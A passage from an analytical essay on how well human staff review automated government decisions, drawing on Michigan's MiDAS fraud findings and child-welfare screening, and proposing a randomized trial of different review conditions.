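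*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with similar time pressure. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how a language model had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the model tended to misjudge, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops recorded participants' experiences but did not establish how many errors they caught, so the preferred methods still need to be tested.

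### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan offers a rare and much larger comparison between decisions made with and without staff. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud among benefit claimants. According to Government Technology, the program could find a person guilty of fraud without any human check from October 2013 to August 2015, and some of the cases went back to 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the program flagged 53,633 cases in this period, and that the state found 93% of those it had re-examined were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the counts as 20,965 of 22,427.

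The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began re-examining about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The figures do not establish that staff involvement halved the error rate. If both groups had started with the same mix of cases, about 935 of every 1,000 flags would have been wrong and 65 right. For only 47.5% of the findings that remained after staff involvement to be wrong, staff would have had to clear about 876 of the 935 innocent people and none of the guilty. They would have caught 94% of the wrong flags, a far higher rate than hotline staff achieved with their false alarms. The two groups more probably contained different kinds of case from the start. The count was also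 interim, covering about half of the 28,000 findings.

The comparison does show that involving staff did not guarantee a correct finding, since almost half of the findings they took part in were wrong. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages across the weeks of the quarter. For example, a woman might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose her job and claim benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, her $6,000 comes to about $462 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages while claiming. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same kind of mistake.

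A staff member who asked her employer for weekly figures would have cleared her in minutes, but one who only compared the averaged figure with her benefit claim would have wrongly confirmed the fraud finding. The agency's account does not describe what staff looked at, but the number of reversals that involved averages suggests that many staff relied on the program's figures.

When software is wrong this often, almost any independent check is an improvement. If 935 of 1,000 findings are wrong, tossing a coin to decide which ones to overturn would correct about 467 and wrongly overturn about 33. A low error rate among the people staff cleared would therefore be weak evidence that the review was good.

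### Why the results conflict

Reviewers' access to independent evidence is the clearest difference between the settings where review worked and those where it did not. Hotline staff had the call and the original records. The Colorado teams had the allegation, criminal records and colleagues who remembered earlier investigations. In Michigan, weekly wages would have cleared many people, but the averages concealed them. A reviewer who has only the software's inputs can find a mistake in the calculation but not in the inputs.

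How reviewers use their time seems to matter more than how long they deliberate. The Colorado teams decided each case within minutes, but they shared the work, with one person looking up a record while another took notes. A lone reviewer who has to open five databases in the same few minutes is likely to do worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on software.

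Reviewers need authority to override decisions, but the evidence does not suggest that this authority has to be unlimited. Hotline staff overrode about a third of the mandatory labels even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Like the second signature in the example above, that requirement may have prevented some bad overrides. Reviewers must also be able to use their authority in practice. The law gave the Australian officials new discretion over benefit cancellations, but the option did not appear on their screens, and they never used it.

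Incentives can affect which decisions reviewers question. A hotline worker who closes a report may later learn that the child was hurt, which gives her a stronger reason to doubt a low score than a high one. That would explain why staff caught the two kinds of error so unequally, although the study did not test it. In the European experiment, loyalty to the employer worked against fairness. In Polish job centres, managers who discouraged changes gave advisers a reason to keep the software's categories. An office that counts only the files an official closes also gives her a reason to accept the software's output.

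Whether reviewers catch wrong decisions also depends on the kind of decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, while most studies of algorithm aversion concern predictions. Software tends to predict reoffending better than people do, so many human overrides make the decision worse. The same reasoning does not apply to facts an official can look up.

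The last difference is whether reviewers form a view before they see the output. In Colorado, someone read the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score, though the team did not record a decision at that point. Hotline staff heard the call before they saw the output. Neither study varied the order, so its effect is unknown, but there is a good argument for having officials decide first. An official who has already decided cannot simply go along with the software's answer, and the office can use disagreements to identify cases to check.

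Suppose an official decides all 10,000 claims herself and gets 5% wrong, while the software gets 2% wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the two disagree on 680 claims, which include 190 of the software's 200 errors. If a third person settles these 680 claims and is right 90% of the time, 68 will be wrong. Another ten errors remain because the official and the software both made them, so the total falls from 200 to 78. If the official instead overruled the software whenever they disagreed, there would be 500 errors.

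This method requires someone to decide every claim by hand, which removes most of the reason for buying the software. An office could do this only for refusals or for a random share of claims. The calculation is also wrong if the errors are related, because an official and a programmer who misread the same section of an act will agree on the wrong answer.

### A trial of the conditions of review

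A trial could distinguish between these explanations while officials still review every claim. It should use decisions that have a right answer, such as whether a person's income entitles her to a benefit. For each claim, the office would record the software's result and the official's. Where the two agree, review does not change the decision, so it can help or harm claimants only where they differ.

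Where the official and the software disagreed, experts would decide the claim from the original documents, without knowing which result came from the software. The claimant would receive the experts' decision. In the first example, the experts would read 610 of 10,000 files. They would also read a random sample of the claims on which the official and the software agreed, to estimate how many errors both had missed.

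Researchers would randomly assign 40,000 claims to four conditions. Officials would work from either the original documents or the software's summary of them, and would decide either before or after seeing the software's result. A randomly chosen half of the participating offices would give officials twice as much time per file. The trial should run for at least two years and include new staff who have never decided claims by hand, because performance will decline if Bainbridge's argument is correct.

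If officials made more good changes than bad ones only when they had the original documents, access to independent evidence would explain much of the conflict. If they made more bad changes than good ones in every condition, Green's criticism would hold for this kind of decision, and the office should stop having officials review every result. If officials did well in the first months but poorly by the end, one-off experiments would have overestimated how well review works.

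Researchers would need to study more claims to detect a small difference. A cautious reviewer who made 60 good changes and 49 bad ones in 10,000 claims might have been lucky, and it would take at least four times as many claims to be reasonably sure that she was helping.

Risk scores need a different kind of trial, because experts cannot look up what will happen to a child. Researchers would have to assign families at random to different forms of review and follow them through hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did. Even with 4,681 children, their main result was only just statistically significant, and the difference between two forms of review would probably be smaller than the difference between having a score and not having one.
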